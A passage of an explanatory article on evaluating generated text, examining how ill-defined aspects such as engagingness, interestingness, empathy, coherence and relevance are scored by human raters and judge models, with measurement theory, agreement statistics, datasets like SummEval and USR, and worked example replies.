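# Undefined aspects in the evaluation of generated text: engagingness, interestingness, empathy and the judge model's reading of them

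## How a text is scored on an aspect

Generated text is hard to grade because a news article has many good summaries and a remark in conversation has many good replies. Researchers therefore divide quality into named aspects, such as coherence, fluency, relevance, engagingness and empathy, and ask an evaluator to score the text on each. The evaluator was usually a person for a long time, but is now often a judge model, a large language model prompted or trained to score or compare generated texts. Yang, Feldhus and colleagues (2026), in *What Are We Measuring in NLG?*, reviewed 3,334 papers on text generation and found that under 1% used judge models before 2023, compared with 46% in 2025. The share using human evaluation fell from 51% in 2020 to 43% in 2025.

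### The scoring procedure

A score is the output of a procedure with four inputs:

score = f(text, criterion, scale, evaluator)

The text comes with whatever it responds to, such as the source article or the conversation so far. The criterion is the wording that describes the aspect to the evaluator, and it may be only the aspect's name. The scale might run from 1 to 5. Changing any of the four can change the score.

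*LLMs-as-Judges* (Li, Dong and colleagues, 2024) writes the procedure slightly differently, with the evaluator itself as the function. Its inputs are the item, the criteria, an optional reference text and a type of evaluation. The type is pointwise when the judge model scores one text at a time, pairwise when it picks the better of two, and listwise when it ranks a list. Results from one type do not always match those from another. A judge model may give one text a 5 and another a 4, but prefer the second when it compares the two.

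The simplest way to get a number out of a judge model is to have it print one. Liu, Iter and colleagues (2023), in *G-Eval*, found that models mostly print whole numbers, and that on some tasks one number (say, 3 on a scale of 1 to 5) dominates, so that many texts tie. Their remedy uses the probability *p* that the model gives to each possible score *s*, and takes the weighted average:

score = Σ p(sᵢ) × sᵢ

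A model that puts probability 0.3 on a score of 2, 0.6 on a 3 and 0.1 on a 4 thus gives the text a score of 2.8. The decimals separate texts that would otherwise tie, but the meaning of the aspect still has to come from the criterion.

Take a short dialogue that Lin and Chen (2023), in *LLM-Eval*, use as an illustration. One speaker mentions a cat that likes to eat cream, the other warns against giving it too much, and the reply to evaluate is "Don't worry, I only give a little bit as a treat." A researcher who wants to know how engaging this reply is could write a very short prompt:

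> Rate the engagingness of the reply from 1 to 5.

Or she could define the word:

> Rate the engagingness of the reply from 1 to 5. Engagingness means how much the reply gives the other speaker to respond to. 1: a generic reply that would fit almost any conversation. 3: an opinion or personal detail that the other speaker could take up. 5: a surprising fact, or a question that invites a long answer. Ignore grammar and spelling.

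The short prompt doesn't specify who should feel engaged, whether the other speaker, a bystander reading the transcript, or an average user. It also doesn't define whether engagingness depends on the content, the warmth of the tone, or the chance that the conversation continues, or what separates a 3 from a 4. An evaluator who finds warmth engaging could reasonably give the cream reply a 4, while one who looks for a question or a new topic could just as reasonably give it a 2. The longer prompt settles most of these questions, though not who should find the reply surprising, and would probably lead to a score near 3.

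Published prompts come in both kinds. Lin and Chen ask for appropriateness, content, grammar and relevance scores in a single call, and their sample description of content is just "content score in the range of 0 to 100". In their worked example, the cream reply gets 2.0 out of 5 for relevance. That looks low for a reply that directly answers a warning, but it is hard to call the score wrong without a definition of relevance.

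### Four levels of measurement

Political scientists had the same difficulty with words like "democracy". *Measurement Validity* (Adcock and Collier, 2001) addresses it with a four-level scheme, which *Neither Valid nor Reliable?* (Chehbouni, Haddou and colleagues, 2025) applies to judge models. The *background concept* is the whole range of meanings people attach to a word. The *systematized concept* is the formulation a researcher adopts, usually with an explicit definition. The *measure* is the procedure for giving scores, and the *scores* are its results.

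| Level | Democracy | Engagingness of a chatbot reply |
|---|---|---|
| Background concept | Everything people mean by "democracy", from elections to social equality | Everything people mean by "engaging" |
| Systematized concept | A definition in terms of electoral procedures | How much the reply gives the other speaker to respond to |
| Measure | Rules for rating countries out of 10 | Prompt, scale and judge model |
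| Score | 5 for Mexico before 2000 | 3 for the cream reply |

Adcock and Collier call the step from the background concept to the systematized concept *conceptualization*, and the step from there to the measure *operationalization*. The short prompt skips conceptualization, going straight from the first row of the table to the third. The evaluator therefore has to supply the systematized concept, usually without recording how.

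Someone who objects to Mexico's 5 may mean that the rating rules fail to capture the researcher's definition of democracy, or that the definition itself is bad. Adcock and Collier count only the first objection as a question of validity. They want both arguments to take place, but separately, because a test of validity needs something specific to test against. They warn that if the only standard is a background concept with several competing meanings, the answer may differ for each meaning. For example, scores from the short prompt might be a decent measure of warmth but a poor measure of whether people want to keep talking.

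They think a researcher should define a word within the fairly stable range of meanings that a field usually shares for the concept, because a definition from outside that range invites misunderstanding. They also think a definition needs more than one sentence, since a proper account also covers the concept's internal parts and its relation to neighbouring concepts. Some words, such as their example "triangle", need little of this work because nearly everyone already understands them the same way.

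### Terms for what can go wrong

A word is *ambiguous* if it has several distinct meanings, and *vague* if a single meaning has no sharp boundary. *Ambiguity Collapse by LLMs* (Gur-Arieh, Wang and Fazelpour, 2026) illustrates ambiguity with "harmful", which can refer to physical, emotional or reputational harm, and vagueness with "tall", since no particular height makes a person tall. Many words are both ambiguous and vague. Even if "harmful" refers only to emotional harm, some cases are borderline. In a scoring prompt, a definition mainly addresses ambiguity, while descriptions of the score levels mainly address vagueness. A rubric (a written set of criteria) often contains both a definition and level descriptions.

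*Reliability* is how consistently repeated measurement gives the same result, so a judge model that gives the cream reply a 4, then a 2, then a 5 is unreliable. *Validity* is how well a score reflects the construct, the unobservable quality it is meant to measure. A judge model that gives every long reply a 5 for engagingness may give the same scores every time and still be measuring length. Adcock and Collier tie reliability to random error and validity mainly to systematic error, or bias. They also report that methodologists disagree over whether unreliable scores can be valid. Some think they can if they are right on average, while others think validity requires reliability.

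Nobody can observe a construct directly, so the evidence for validity is indirect. *Convergent validity* means that a measure agrees with other measures of the same construct, as when replies with high engagingness scores also keep users talking longer. *Discriminant validity* means that a measure is independent of constructs it is not meant to measure, as when adding spelling mistakes to a reply does not change its engagingness score. Both tests require a definition of the construct, since time spent talking is a second measure of engagingness only if we define engagingness in terms of keeping people in the conversation.

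### How to put a number on agreement

Studies of judge models mostly report how closely the model's scores match people's scores. One common statistic is a rank correlation, which compares only the order in which two evaluators place the same texts. Spearman's correlation converts each evaluator's scores to ranks and measures how strongly the two sets of ranks are correlated. Kendall's tau compares how the evaluators order each pair of texts. Four summaries make six pairs, and if two evaluators order five of them the same way and one the opposite way, tau is (5 − 1)/6, or about 0.67. Ties need a correction. Both statistics run from 1 for identical order, through 0 for no relation, to −1 for reversed order.

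Krippendorff's alpha is stricter, since it compares the scores themselves:

α = 1 − (observed disagreement / disagreement expected by chance)

The agreement coefficient is 1 when the scores agree perfectly and 0 when they agree no better than if they had been shuffled at random. The version for numerical scales squares the difference between two scores, so one large disagreement lowers the coefficient more than several small ones.

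Two raters can have a perfect rank correlation and an alpha of 0. Suppose one rater gives three texts 1, 2 and 3, and another gives the same texts 3, 4 and 5. Their rank correlation is 1 because they put the texts in the same order. But the squared gap between their scores is 4 on every text, which is also the average squared gap between any two of the six scores, so alpha is 0. The raters differ in *severity*, an evaluator's constant tendency to score lower than others do, which affects alpha but not rank correlation. A high rank correlation is therefore good evidence that a judge model can sort texts, but not that its 4 is the same as a person's 4.

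### Two sets of human ratings

Two collections of human ratings come up again and again in tests of judge models, one for summaries and one for dialogue.

*SummEval* (Fabbri, Kryściński and colleagues, 2020) covers 100 news articles, each summarized by 16 models. Five crowd workers and three experts rated each summary on four aspects, producing 12,800 sets of ratings. The experts had all written conference papers or a senior thesis on summarization. Annotators saw each article with five summaries at a time, always including the reference summary as a common point of comparison.

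Mehri and Eskenazi (2020), in *USR*, collected human ratings to test an automatic metric for dialogue, and other researchers have reused those ratings. The best-known part draws on Topical-Chat, a set of conversations in which each reply is supposed to use a given fact. This part has 60 conversations with six candidate replies each: four from one model under different settings, the original human reply, and a new human one. Six dialogue researchers rated the 360 replies, with three rating each reply. They did a trial round, discussed it, and revised the instructions before the main round.

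| Ratings | Aspect | Scale | What annotators had to judge |
|---|---|---|---|
| SummEval | Coherence | 1–5 | Whether the sentences build into an organized whole |
| SummEval | Consistency | 1–5 | Whether the article supports every statement |
| SummEval | Fluency | 1–5 | The quality of individual sentences, including grammar |
| SummEval | Relevance | 1–5 | Whether the summary keeps to the important content, without redundancy |
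| USR Topical-Chat | Understandable | 0–1 | Whether one can tell what the speaker is trying to say |
| USR Topical-Chat | Natural | 1–3 | Whether a person would naturally say it |
| USR Topical-Chat | Maintains Context | 1–3 | Whether it is a valid continuation of the conversation |
| USR Topical-Chat | Interesting | 1–3 | Whether it is dull or interesting |
| USR Topical-Chat | Uses Knowledge | 0–1 | Whether it uses the given fact |
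| USR Topical-Chat | Overall Quality | 1–5 | The overall impression, given the other answers |

Written definitions alone did not produce agreement in SummEval. Alpha was 0.49 among the crowd workers and 0.41 among the experts. The experts then reviewed their largest disagreements with access to one another's scores, and alpha rose to 0.71. Seeing those scores must account for some of the rise, so 0.71 overstates how well three experts would agree on their own. Coherence and relevance remained the most disputed aspects. The crowd workers' average scores had almost no correlation with the experts' average scores.

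Experts and crowd workers scored one summary very differently, although they had the same instructions. The summary was factually accurate but repetitive, at one point using the word "camera" three times in a row. The experts gave it 5.0 for consistency and 1.7 for fluency, while the crowd workers gave it 3.2 and 2.8.

Researchers who test judge models on SummEval don't always keep its wording. Chehbouni and colleagues found three papers that each used a different prompt for fluency. Liu and colleagues keep SummEval's definition of coherence but have the model write its own evaluation steps. One of its steps for coherence is to check that the summary covers the article's main topic and key points, which is part of relevance in SummEval.

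Mehri and Eskenazi were unusually careful about "Interesting". They point out that some people find football interesting and others don't, so they gave annotators a fixed definition, which they admit is rigid. A 1 is generic and dull, such as "thats true . i agree ." A 2 could engage the listener, for instance with an opinion or a thought. One example of a 2 is a reply that declares love for the quarterback Tom Brady twice in a row. A 3 is "very interesting or presents an interesting fact". This definition uses the word it is supposed to explain, so annotators have to rely heavily on the examples.

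Mehri and Eskenazi measured agreement by averaging the correlations between pairs of annotators. They preferred this to Cohen's kappa, another agreement statistic, because a correlation takes into account that a 4 is closer to a 5 than to a 1. Spearman's correlation was 0.58 for Interesting, 0.49 for Natural, and highest, at 0.72, for Overall Quality, which had the least rigid instructions. These correlations do not show whether some annotators scored more harshly than others.

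The annotators rated Topical-Chat replies on six qualities, none of which was called engagingness. Liu and colleagues, following an earlier study, report results on this dataset for naturalness, coherence, engagingness and groundedness. Of the six original qualities, Interesting is the closest to engagingness. If the Interesting ratings were relabelled as engagingness, the judge model's engagingness scores are being compared with annotators' judgments of whether a reply was dull.

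## Why engagingness, interestingness and empathy have no agreed meaning

*MEEP* (Ferron, Shore and colleagues, 2023) reprints, with slight edits, the prompt that Liu and colleagues used for engagingness. The prompt has the judge model decide whether a reply is dull or interesting, and its three score levels are nearly the ones that Mehri and Eskenazi wrote for "Interesting", so a scale for interestingness was relabelled as one for engagingness. *MEEP* also lists two other automatic metrics that use the two words interchangeably, and mentions metrics that come with no definition and learn from whatever the annotators took "engaging" to mean.

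Loose naming is also common in research on creative text generation. In *Human Evaluation of Creative NLG Systems*, Hämäläinen and Alnajjar (2021) reviewed 23 papers from two 2020 conferences about systems that write things like poems, puns and song lyrics. Most of the papers didn't explain why they chose the aspects that people rated. Across the papers, novelty was called originality, novelty, surprise or unpredictability, and its opposite was called typicality. Two papers justified their questions by citing an earlier paper on generated poetry, which gave no reason for them either.

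Careless naming is only part of the problem. Engagingness, interestingness and empathy each have several reasonable meanings, even when defined with care, and a text that does well on one meaning can do badly on another.

### Engagingness

Calling a reply engaging can describe the text, how a reader feels, or what the reader does next. Ferron and colleagues cover all three, starting from dictionary definitions that connect the word with attention, interest and participation, and then proposing five dimensions. The last column below, which we added, lists where an evaluator would have to look for each dimension.

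| Dimension | What an engaging reply does | Where to look |
|---|---|---|
| Response diversity | Avoids being repetitive or generic | The text, next to other replies |
| Interactional quality | Gets the other person to respond, and to respond well | The other person's next turn |
| Interestingness | Appeals through its content | The reader's reaction |
| Contextual specificity | Fits this conversation in particular | The text and the conversation so far |
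| Othering | Makes the other person feel they belong, not like an outsider | The reader's feelings |

The prompt lists six qualities because it separates the chance of getting any response from the chance of getting a good one. It gives them no weights, so the judge model has to resolve conflicts between them. An insult, for example, is very likely to get a response but very unlikely to make anyone feel they belong.

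Ferron and colleagues think interestingness is necessary for engagingness but distinct from it, because interestingness is about factual appeal and engagingness is about active participation. They also test a prompt adapted from instructions for human annotators, in which a reply is engaging if it "can engage the user", and one example of a top score is the question "What kind of shows do you like?" The dull-or-interesting prompt is also supposed to measure engagingness, but it would probably give that question the lowest score, because the question is generic and contains neither an opinion nor a fact.

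Other researchers define engagingness by how people behave. EnDex, a metric that Ferron and colleagues use for comparison, was trained to score engagingness using people's reactions to Reddit posts. A comment that makes people angry enough to reply could therefore score well. A more unusual reading appears in Hämäläinen and Alnajjar's survey, where a paper on collaborative dialogue treated engagement as a matter of revealing and concealing.

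The clearest case of engagingness as a feeling is *What makes a good conversation?*, a 2019 study by Abigail See and colleagues. It uses PersonaChat, a task in which two strangers each play a character and get to know each other. Crowd workers chatted for six turns with one of 28 versions of a chatbot and then answered multiple-choice questions. The question for engagingness was about the partner, "How much did you enjoy talking to this user?", and the question for interestingness was about the conversation, "How interesting or boring did you find this conversation?" Both are about the rater's own experience, whereas the annotators in *USR* read someone else's conversation.

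That difference may have affected the results. See and colleagues expected versions of the chatbot that used rarer, more specific words to be more interesting. Those versions got higher engagingness ratings, but their interestingness ratings barely changed. So they ran a follow-up in which crowd workers read two conversations and chose the speaker who was more interesting to talk to. The three more specific versions beat the ordinary one in 84.1%, 75.5% and 56.2% of comparisons.

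One proposed explanation is that the original raters judged the getting-to-know-you task rather than the chatbot, and that task can only be so interesting. The other is that interestingness is so subjective that scores from different raters are hard to put on one scale. The follow-up can't distinguish between these explanations, because it changed what raters were asked to judge, replaced scores with a choice between two options, and used bystanders instead of participants. Its raters also didn't all have the same thing in mind. The most common reasons for their choices included more information, better flow and being funny.

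Ferron and colleagues accept enjoyment as a reliable proxy for engagingness. The two surely often go together, but someone can enjoy a short chat and be happy to end it, or argue for an hour with a person they can't stand.

"Engaging" is also easily confused with "engaged". In *What Makes a Good Conversation?* (2019), a separate study that shares See's title, people said they valued a partner who pays attention and shows engagement, which one of them explained as wanting to know what comes next. So people might call a chatbot engaging because it listens well or because what it says interests them. See and colleagues asked about enjoyment and listening separately. People most enjoyed talking to a version of the chatbot that asked a question in about 66% of its turns, but the version they rated the best listener did so in about 49%.

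### Interestingness

*Cube Interestingness* (2022), a paper on data analysis, reports no known formal definition of interestingness and cites dictionaries, which define "interest" both as a feeling and as the quality in a thing that arouses the feeling. Even the quality depends on who is reading, so a judge model that has only the text may not be able to score it reliably.

In the psychologist Paul Silvia's theory, which Noba's *Knowledge Emotions* presents for students, interest depends on two *appraisals*, or judgments a person makes about an event. The first is whether the event is new, unexpected or complex. The second is *coping potential*, which here means whether the person feels able to understand it. People find new things interesting when they feel able to understand them and confusing when they don't.

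Suppose a chatbot tells the owner of a cat that eats cream that most adult cats digest lactose poorly. The owner may find this interesting because it is new and easy to follow. A vet has known it for years, and the same sentence may confuse a small child who has never heard of lactose.

Experts sometimes find things more interesting than novices do. In a study that Noba describes, film experts found short clips from films submitted to a local festival more interesting and less confusing than novices did. A similar study with experimental visual art had the same result. Expertise makes some things less new, but it also makes difficult things easier to understand. An introduction may therefore bore an expert and fascinate a novice, while a technical paper may do the reverse.

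Two appraisals may not be enough. *Interest and Confusion Contrasting Theoretical Approaches*, which tests Silvia's theory on metaphorical sentences, notes evidence that other appraisals matter. Erdemli, Audrin and Sander (2025), in *An Integrative Appraisal Model of Epistemic Curiosity*, propose that people become curious about a gap in their knowledge when they find it relevant and see it positively. Someone without a cat could find the fact about lactose new and understandable and still not care. To score interestingness, then, an evaluator has to assume a reader with particular knowledge and concerns, and none of the prompts above describes such a reader.

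Restricting the subject does not fully settle what "interesting" means. *A Matter of Interest* (2025) studies what makes maths problems interesting, and includes a prompt for a language model to rate eleven possible reasons by importance. Some concern the problem's statement, such as being simple and elegant, while others concern its solution, such as needing no sophisticated techniques, or its connections to other areas of mathematics. Another is that the problem seems very different from any the solver has seen, which nobody could judge from the problem alone. A problem with an ugly statement and a beautiful proof would do well on some of these and badly on others.

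In *LaMDA* (2022), crowd workers labelled each reply from Google's dialogue model as interesting or not. They were to call a reply interesting if it was likely to "catch someone's attention" or "arouse their curiosity", or if it was unexpected, witty or insightful. Any one of these was enough, so a good joke and a deep insight got the same label. Raters also had to predict how an unspecified "someone" would react, while See's raters only had to report their own reaction.

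The motivating example in *LaMDA* doesn't fit its definition of interestingness especially well. Asked how to throw a ball, a chatbot could say to pick it up and then throw it, which makes sense and answers the question. The paper describes a reply covering the grip and arm movement as deeper and more satisfying. That reply is more useful, but it isn't witty or unexpected, and many people would call the improvement helpfulness.

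The labelling procedure adds to the definition. If a crowd worker did not mark a reply as making sense, it automatically counted as neither specific nor interesting. If they did not mark it as specific to the conversation, it automatically counted as uninteresting, so a witty line that would work in any conversation can't count as interesting. If specific replies tend to be interesting in these data, that is partly because of this rule.

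Five crowd workers labelled each reply, and a reply counted as interesting if at least three said it was. If 40% of all possible raters would find a reply interesting, five raters picked at random would give it that label about 32% of the time. For a reply that 60% would find interesting, the figure is about 68%. In both cases raters are divided, but the final label doesn't show it.

*LaMDA* also separates interestingness from the ability to keep the user interacting, and the LaMDA team wanted the first without the second. Liu and colleagues' prompt instead equates interestingness with engagingness, while Ferron and colleagues treat interestingness as one part of engagingness.

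### Empathy

*Empathy: A Review of the Concept* (Cuff, Brown and colleagues, 2016) examined 43 definitions of empathy. *Empathic Prompting* (Stacchio, Ubaldi and colleagues, 2025) draws on a later analysis with four recurring themes: understanding another person's inner world, being emotionally affected by it, sharing the person's feeling, and remaining aware that the feeling is the other person's. Someone can have some of these without the others. An interrogator may understand how frightened a suspect is and feel nothing, and a baby that cries when other babies cry may share a feeling without understanding it.

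All four describe what goes on inside a person, but an evaluator of generated text has only the words. Stacchio and colleagues are interested in whether a chatbot can convey an empathetic tone, and explicitly don't claim that language models have genuine empathy. For text, the practical choice is usually between *expressed* empathy (what the reply communicates) and *perceived* empathy (how the recipient experiences it). Researchers have not always made that choice. In *A Critical Reflection and Forward Perspective on Empathy and Natural Language Processing*, Lahnala, Welch and colleagues (2022) found that definitions in the field were often missing or abstract, and that researchers overemphasized emotion at the expense of understanding.

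A well-known scheme for expressed empathy is EPITOME, from *A Computational Approach to Understanding Empathy Expressed in Text-Based Mental Health Support* (Sharma, Miner and colleagues, 2020). It covers three ways of communicating empathy, each with a score of 0 if absent, 1 if weak and 2 if strong:

- *Emotional reactions* express warmth, compassion or concern for the other person.
- *Interpretations* communicate an understanding of what the person feels or has been through. Just claiming to understand is weak, while naming the feeling is strong.
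- *Explorations* ask about feelings and experiences that the person has not mentioned. A generic question is weak and a specific one is strong.

Sharma and colleagues developed the scheme for people supporting one another online. A supporter can also show strong interpretation by describing a similar experience of their own, which works less well for a chatbot. Stacchio and colleagues instruct theirs not to pretend to have personal experiences, so a sentence that counts as strong empathy from a person would break the chatbot's instructions.

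Perceived empathy needs a different kind of evidence because only the recipient can report it. A judge model can at best predict what the recipient would report. Stacchio and colleagues gave the five people who tried their chatbot a questionnaire on perceived empathy, which covered how emotionally responsive the system seemed and how much they felt understood by it and trusted it.

Judge models usually give one number for empathy, so the prompt has to combine these meanings. Two recent studies combine them differently. Stacchio and colleagues wrote a rubric to help choose a language model for their chatbot. Shi, Mehreen and colleagues (2026), in *Empathy Is Not the Scapegoat for Declines in Factuality and Reliability*, wrote one for replies to mental-health questions.

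| | Stacchio and colleagues | Shi and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Scale | 1–10, in four bands | 1–5 |
| Bottom | No recognition of feelings; dismissive or judgmental | Ignores emotion; blunt, detached or invalidating |
| Middle | 6–8: acknowledges feelings and is kind, but few questions or somewhat directive ones | 3: clear acknowledgement and some support, but rather generic |
| Top | 9–10: clear acknowledgement, warm language, gentle open-ended questions | 5: highly compassionate, validating, nuanced and emotionally precise |
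| Open-ended questions | Needed for a 9 or 10 | Not mentioned |

Replies score higher on both scales if they are warm and acknowledge feelings. But a reply without a question can normally get no more than 8 out of 10 on the first scale, however perceptive it is, while it could get full marks on the second. Expecting a question makes sense for Stacchio and colleagues' chatbot, which is meant to help people explore their emotions and is instructed to be curious and avoid unsolicited advice. Their empathy score therefore partly measures how well a reply suits that purpose.

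Shi and colleagues chose their wording differently, by trying five prompts and keeping the one whose scores agreed best with people's ratings. They tell the judge model not to confuse empathy with correctness, safety or detail, and not to rate generic advice to see a professional as highly empathetic unless it also feels warm. The last instruction addresses an ambiguity, since some people would see a referral as the most caring thing a chatbot could offer.

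### Two replies to a grieving user

Much can depend on the choice of meaning. In a constructed example, a user writes that her father died three weeks ago and that everyone keeps telling her how strong she is. She goes to work, drives home, and sits in the car for a while before going in.

The warm reply is, "I'm so sorry. This breaks my heart, and I'm sending you all the love I can." The perceptive reply is, "Being called strong may leave you no room to fall apart. What goes through your mind in the car?"

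| What empathy means | Warm reply | Perceptive reply | Better reply |
|---|---|---|---|
| Expressing feeling for her (EPITOME's emotional reactions) | 2 | 0 | Warm |
| Showing an understanding of her situation (interpretations) | 0 | 2 | Perceptive |
| Asking about what she has not said (explorations) | 0 | 2 | Perceptive |
| Making her feel cared for (perceived empathy) | Depends on her | Depends on her | Unclear |

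The ranking of the two replies reverses if empathy means understanding instead of expressed feeling. Adding up EPITOME's scores would favour the perceptive reply by 4 to 2, but only because two of the three scores are for things that reply does. Someone who thinks compassion is central to empathy has no reason to weight the three equally.

The perceptive reply does better on the Stacchio scale because it asks an open-ended question. The Shi scale is harder to apply. The warm reply could score a 2 as "generic sympathy" or a 4 as warm and validating. The perceptive reply is emotionally precise but not obviously compassionate, and a 5 requires both. Two careful evaluators could rank the replies in opposite orders without either misreading the scale.

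Perceived empathy depends on what the user wants. She might be tired of condolences and relieved that somebody noticed the car, or she might want comfort and feel analysed. The perceptive reply is also a guess about why she sits in the car. If she sits there to hear the end of a radio programme, the reply shows no understanding, and an evaluator can't tell from her message whether the guess is right.

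### What the scores depend on once a meaning is chosen

Even people who agree on what a term means may apply different standards. Shi and colleagues found that their raters differed widely in both the average and the spread of their empathy ratings for the same texts, partly because some raters were more severe than others. The raters did tend to agree on order, usually rating an empathetic reply above neutral and unempathetic replies to the same question, which is encouraging for comparisons between texts. However, the replies came from language models instructed to make some empathetic and others not, so they were written to differ in empathy. People may agree much less about pairs like the two replies to the grieving user, which are both attempts at empathy.

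Participants in *What Makes a Good Conversation?* said that which qualities are important also depends on the purpose of the conversation and the identity of the partner. In one of Ferron and colleagues' sample conversations, the user says they have to go and that it was nice talking, and the chatbot answers, "Good talking to you too." Human annotators gave this reply an average engagingness of 0.4 on a scale from 0 to 1. The low score is fair if engagingness means prolonging the conversation, but then the way to raise it would be to ask a new question of someone who is trying to leave.

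In another of their samples, a user who doesn't recognize the abbreviation "ML" gets the reply "Yes, machine learning". The annotators gave this reply 0.8, although it looks very plain out of context. With the prompt adapted from the annotators' instructions, GPT-3.5 gave it 0 and ChatGPT gave it 1. One example proves little about either model, but the prompt's wording allows both scores, since the reply doesn't try to move the conversation forward but does give the user what they need to continue.

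Whether a high empathy score is desirable can also depend on the situation. Shi and colleagues built training data with a warm tone for emotional support, a professional one for medical questions and a direct one for maths. A low empathy score for a maths answer may be correct and not a problem.

Engagingness ratings can also depend on how much text is scored. A reply such as "What kind of shows do you like?" can get top marks by itself, and by that standard a chatbot could get top marks every time by always asking a question. See and colleagues' raters, who had whole conversations to go on, gave an average enjoyment score of 2.84 out of 4 to a version that asked a question in 99.5% of its turns, compared with 3.07 for a version that did so in about 66%. The gap is modest next to the ratings' standard deviation of about 0.9, and only 11.9% of raters said that the first version asked too many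 questions. But PersonaChat participants were asked to get to know each other, and See and colleagues suspect that such a chatbot would annoy people more in ordinary social conversation.

Repetition has the same effect on empathy. "That sounds really hard" may be fine to say once but maddening by the fifth time, so an average over single replies can differ a lot from a score for the conversation. Definitions can also become ambiguous when they are applied to whole conversations. Ferron and colleagues reuse most of their wording for single replies, including the likelihood of encouraging "the other participant" to respond. That phrase clearly refers to the person who receives a single reply, but in a whole conversation between two people it could refer to either of them.

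Differences in language and culture also make agreement harder. Ferron and colleagues translated "very engaging" in their prompt into Spanish as "muy interesante", which means "very interesting". The Spanish prompt therefore lists interest as one of the qualities that make a reply interesting, and loses the English prompt's distinction between engaging and interesting. Their Chinese prompt keeps separate words for the two ideas. Word choice is probably the smaller problem, since people who speak the same language can still react differently to a tone or a long answer. Ferron and colleagues acknowledge this, and say that they know nothing about the backgrounds of the crowd workers whose ratings they use. Shi and colleagues warn that their empathy evaluators were trained mainly on English data and may not work across cultures.

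Translated datasets can make the problem hard to notice. For the single-reply tests in Spanish and Chinese, Ferron and colleagues used machine translations of English conversations and kept people's ratings of the English originals. A high correlation on those tests would show that a judge model reading Spanish agrees with people who read English, but not whether Spanish speakers find the replies engaging.

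## How coherence, relevance and appropriateness overlap

Coherence, relevance and appropriateness seem easier to define than engagingness or empathy. Roughly, the parts of a coherent text fit together, a relevant text keeps to the point, and an appropriate one suits the occasion. The main problem is that these meanings overlap. Researchers often define one term using another, so a judge model that scores a reply separately on all three may penalize the same fault three times.

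### Three kinds of overlap

Two studies can both report relevance scores but measure different qualities. *A Survey of Evaluation Metrics Used for NLG Systems* (Sai, Mohankumar and Khapra, 2020) describes a good summary as one that concisely represents the most important or relevant information in the source document. A chatbot usually has no document to select from, so its reply may be relevant just because it responds to what the user said.

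Different names can also refer to the same quality. *Towards Unified Dialogue System Evaluation* (Finch and Choi, 2020) collected definitions from recent work on chatbots. One paper defined coherence as whether the reply is relevant to the input, and another defined relevance as whether the reply is relevant to the query. In a chat, these definitions mean nearly the same thing, but someone searching for earlier results on coherence would find the first paper and miss the second.

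One aspect can also contain another. Another paper in the same survey defines appropriateness in terms of grammar, topic and logic. Under that definition, an off-topic reply loses marks for both relevance and appropriateness, but a relevant reply can still be inappropriate because of its grammar.

### What evaluators compare the text with

Much of the overlap comes from what the evaluator has to look at. *The Human Evaluation Datasheet 1.0* (2021), a form for recording how an evaluation was done, includes a question about whether evaluators assessed the output in its own right, relative to the input, or against something outside the system.

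Coherence is usually a property of the text alone. SummEval, for example, defines it as whether the sentences build into an organized whole, which an evaluator could judge without reading the article. Judging relevance requires the input, because an evaluator has to know what the source said to tell whether a summary keeps the important content. Appropriateness depends on the whole situation, including who is reading and why. *Twenty Years of Confusion in Human Evaluation* (Howcroft, Belz and colleagues, 2020) gives the examples of whether a text considers the parents' emotional state and whether its wording suits the target reader.

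Coherence, relevance and appropriateness are fairly easy to separate in summaries, because they concern the text itself, the source article and the reader, respectively. They are harder to separate in dialogue. The conversation so far is both the chatbot's input and most of what an evaluator knows about the situation, and many researchers want a reply to cohere with that conversation as well as with itself. An evaluator may therefore judge all three aspects by comparing the reply with the same few lines.

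Even "relative to the input" leaves room for disagreement. In one of Sai and colleagues' examples, the question is how jellyfish function without brains or nervous systems, and a sample answer describes them as simple creatures without a backbone that sometimes live for only a couple of hours. The answer is entirely about jellyfish but doesn't address the question. An evaluator who takes relevance to mean staying on the subject could give it full marks, while one who expects the question to be answered could give it the lowest score.

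### Four replies to a stranded traveller

In an invented example, a user writes, "They've cancelled my train to Leeds and I have a job interview there at two. Is there another way to get there?" Suppose for now that coherence means making sense by itself, relevance means answering the question, and appropriateness means having a suitable tone. Each of the following replies fails a different combination of these criteria.

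| | Reply | Coherent | Relevant | Appropriate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Contradictory | "There's a coach at 11:40. It's full, so you'll easily get a seat." | No | Yes | Yes |
| Unhelpful | "Good luck! Have a question ready for the end, because interviewers like that." | Yes | No | Yes |
| Rude | "There's a coach at 11:40. Anyone serious about the job would have gone yesterday." | Yes | Yes | No |
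| Off-topic | "Boring. Let's talk about octopuses. They have three hearts." | Yes | No | No |

The neat result depends on three narrow definitions, chosen so as not to overlap. Definitions from the two surveys give a messier one.

| Aspect and definition | Contradictory | Unhelpful | Rude | Off-topic |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coherence: well structured and logical (Howcroft and colleagues) | Fails | Passes | Passes | Passes |
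| Coherence: relevant to the input (a paper in Finch and Choi) | Passes | Unclear | Passes | Fails |
| Relevance: on topic with the immediate dialogue (Finch and Choi) | Passes | Passes | Passes | Fails |
| Appropriateness: in grammar, topic and logic (a paper in Finch and Choi) | Fails | Passes | Passes | Fails |
| Appropriateness: in the given situation (Howcroft and colleagues) | Fails | Fails | Fails | Fails |

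The two definitions of coherence give opposite verdicts on both the contradictory reply and the off-topic reply. A judge model given only the word "coherence" could reasonably score the octopus reply as a 5 or a 1.

Most of the faults don't belong to a single aspect. The sudden change of subject counts against coherence with the dialogue, relevance, and both versions of appropriateness. The contradiction about the coach is a failure of coherence or of appropriateness, depending on the definition. The interview tip is on topic, because the user mentioned an interview, and only the broadest definition of appropriateness clearly covers what is wrong with it. Rudeness is the only fault that fits a single aspect, though the definition in terms of grammar, topic and logic doesn't cover it.

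Every reply fails the last definition because none meets the needs of someone who has to be in Leeds by two. Appropriateness in this broad sense is close to overall quality, so it is hard to tell from a low score what to fix.

Overlap also changes which replies get a high average. If a developer averaged the three scores in the middle rows of the table, the rude reply would get full marks, and the off-topic reply would fail all three, mainly for one fault. Here the three scores mostly measure whether a reply is on topic, so they are not three independent pieces of evidence.

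### From 204 names to 71 aspects

Howcroft and colleagues measured how common such confusion was in published research. From all 578 papers at the main specialist conferences on text generation between 2000 and 2019, they selected 165 that reported a human evaluation. Those papers contained 478 evaluations, each of a single aspect, or nearly three per paper.

The papers did not name the aspect being evaluated in 98 of the 478 evaluations, did not define it in 279, and did not report the question put to evaluators in 311. Just over half of the papers defined none of their aspects, although the review's conclusion puts the share with missing definitions at about two-thirds.

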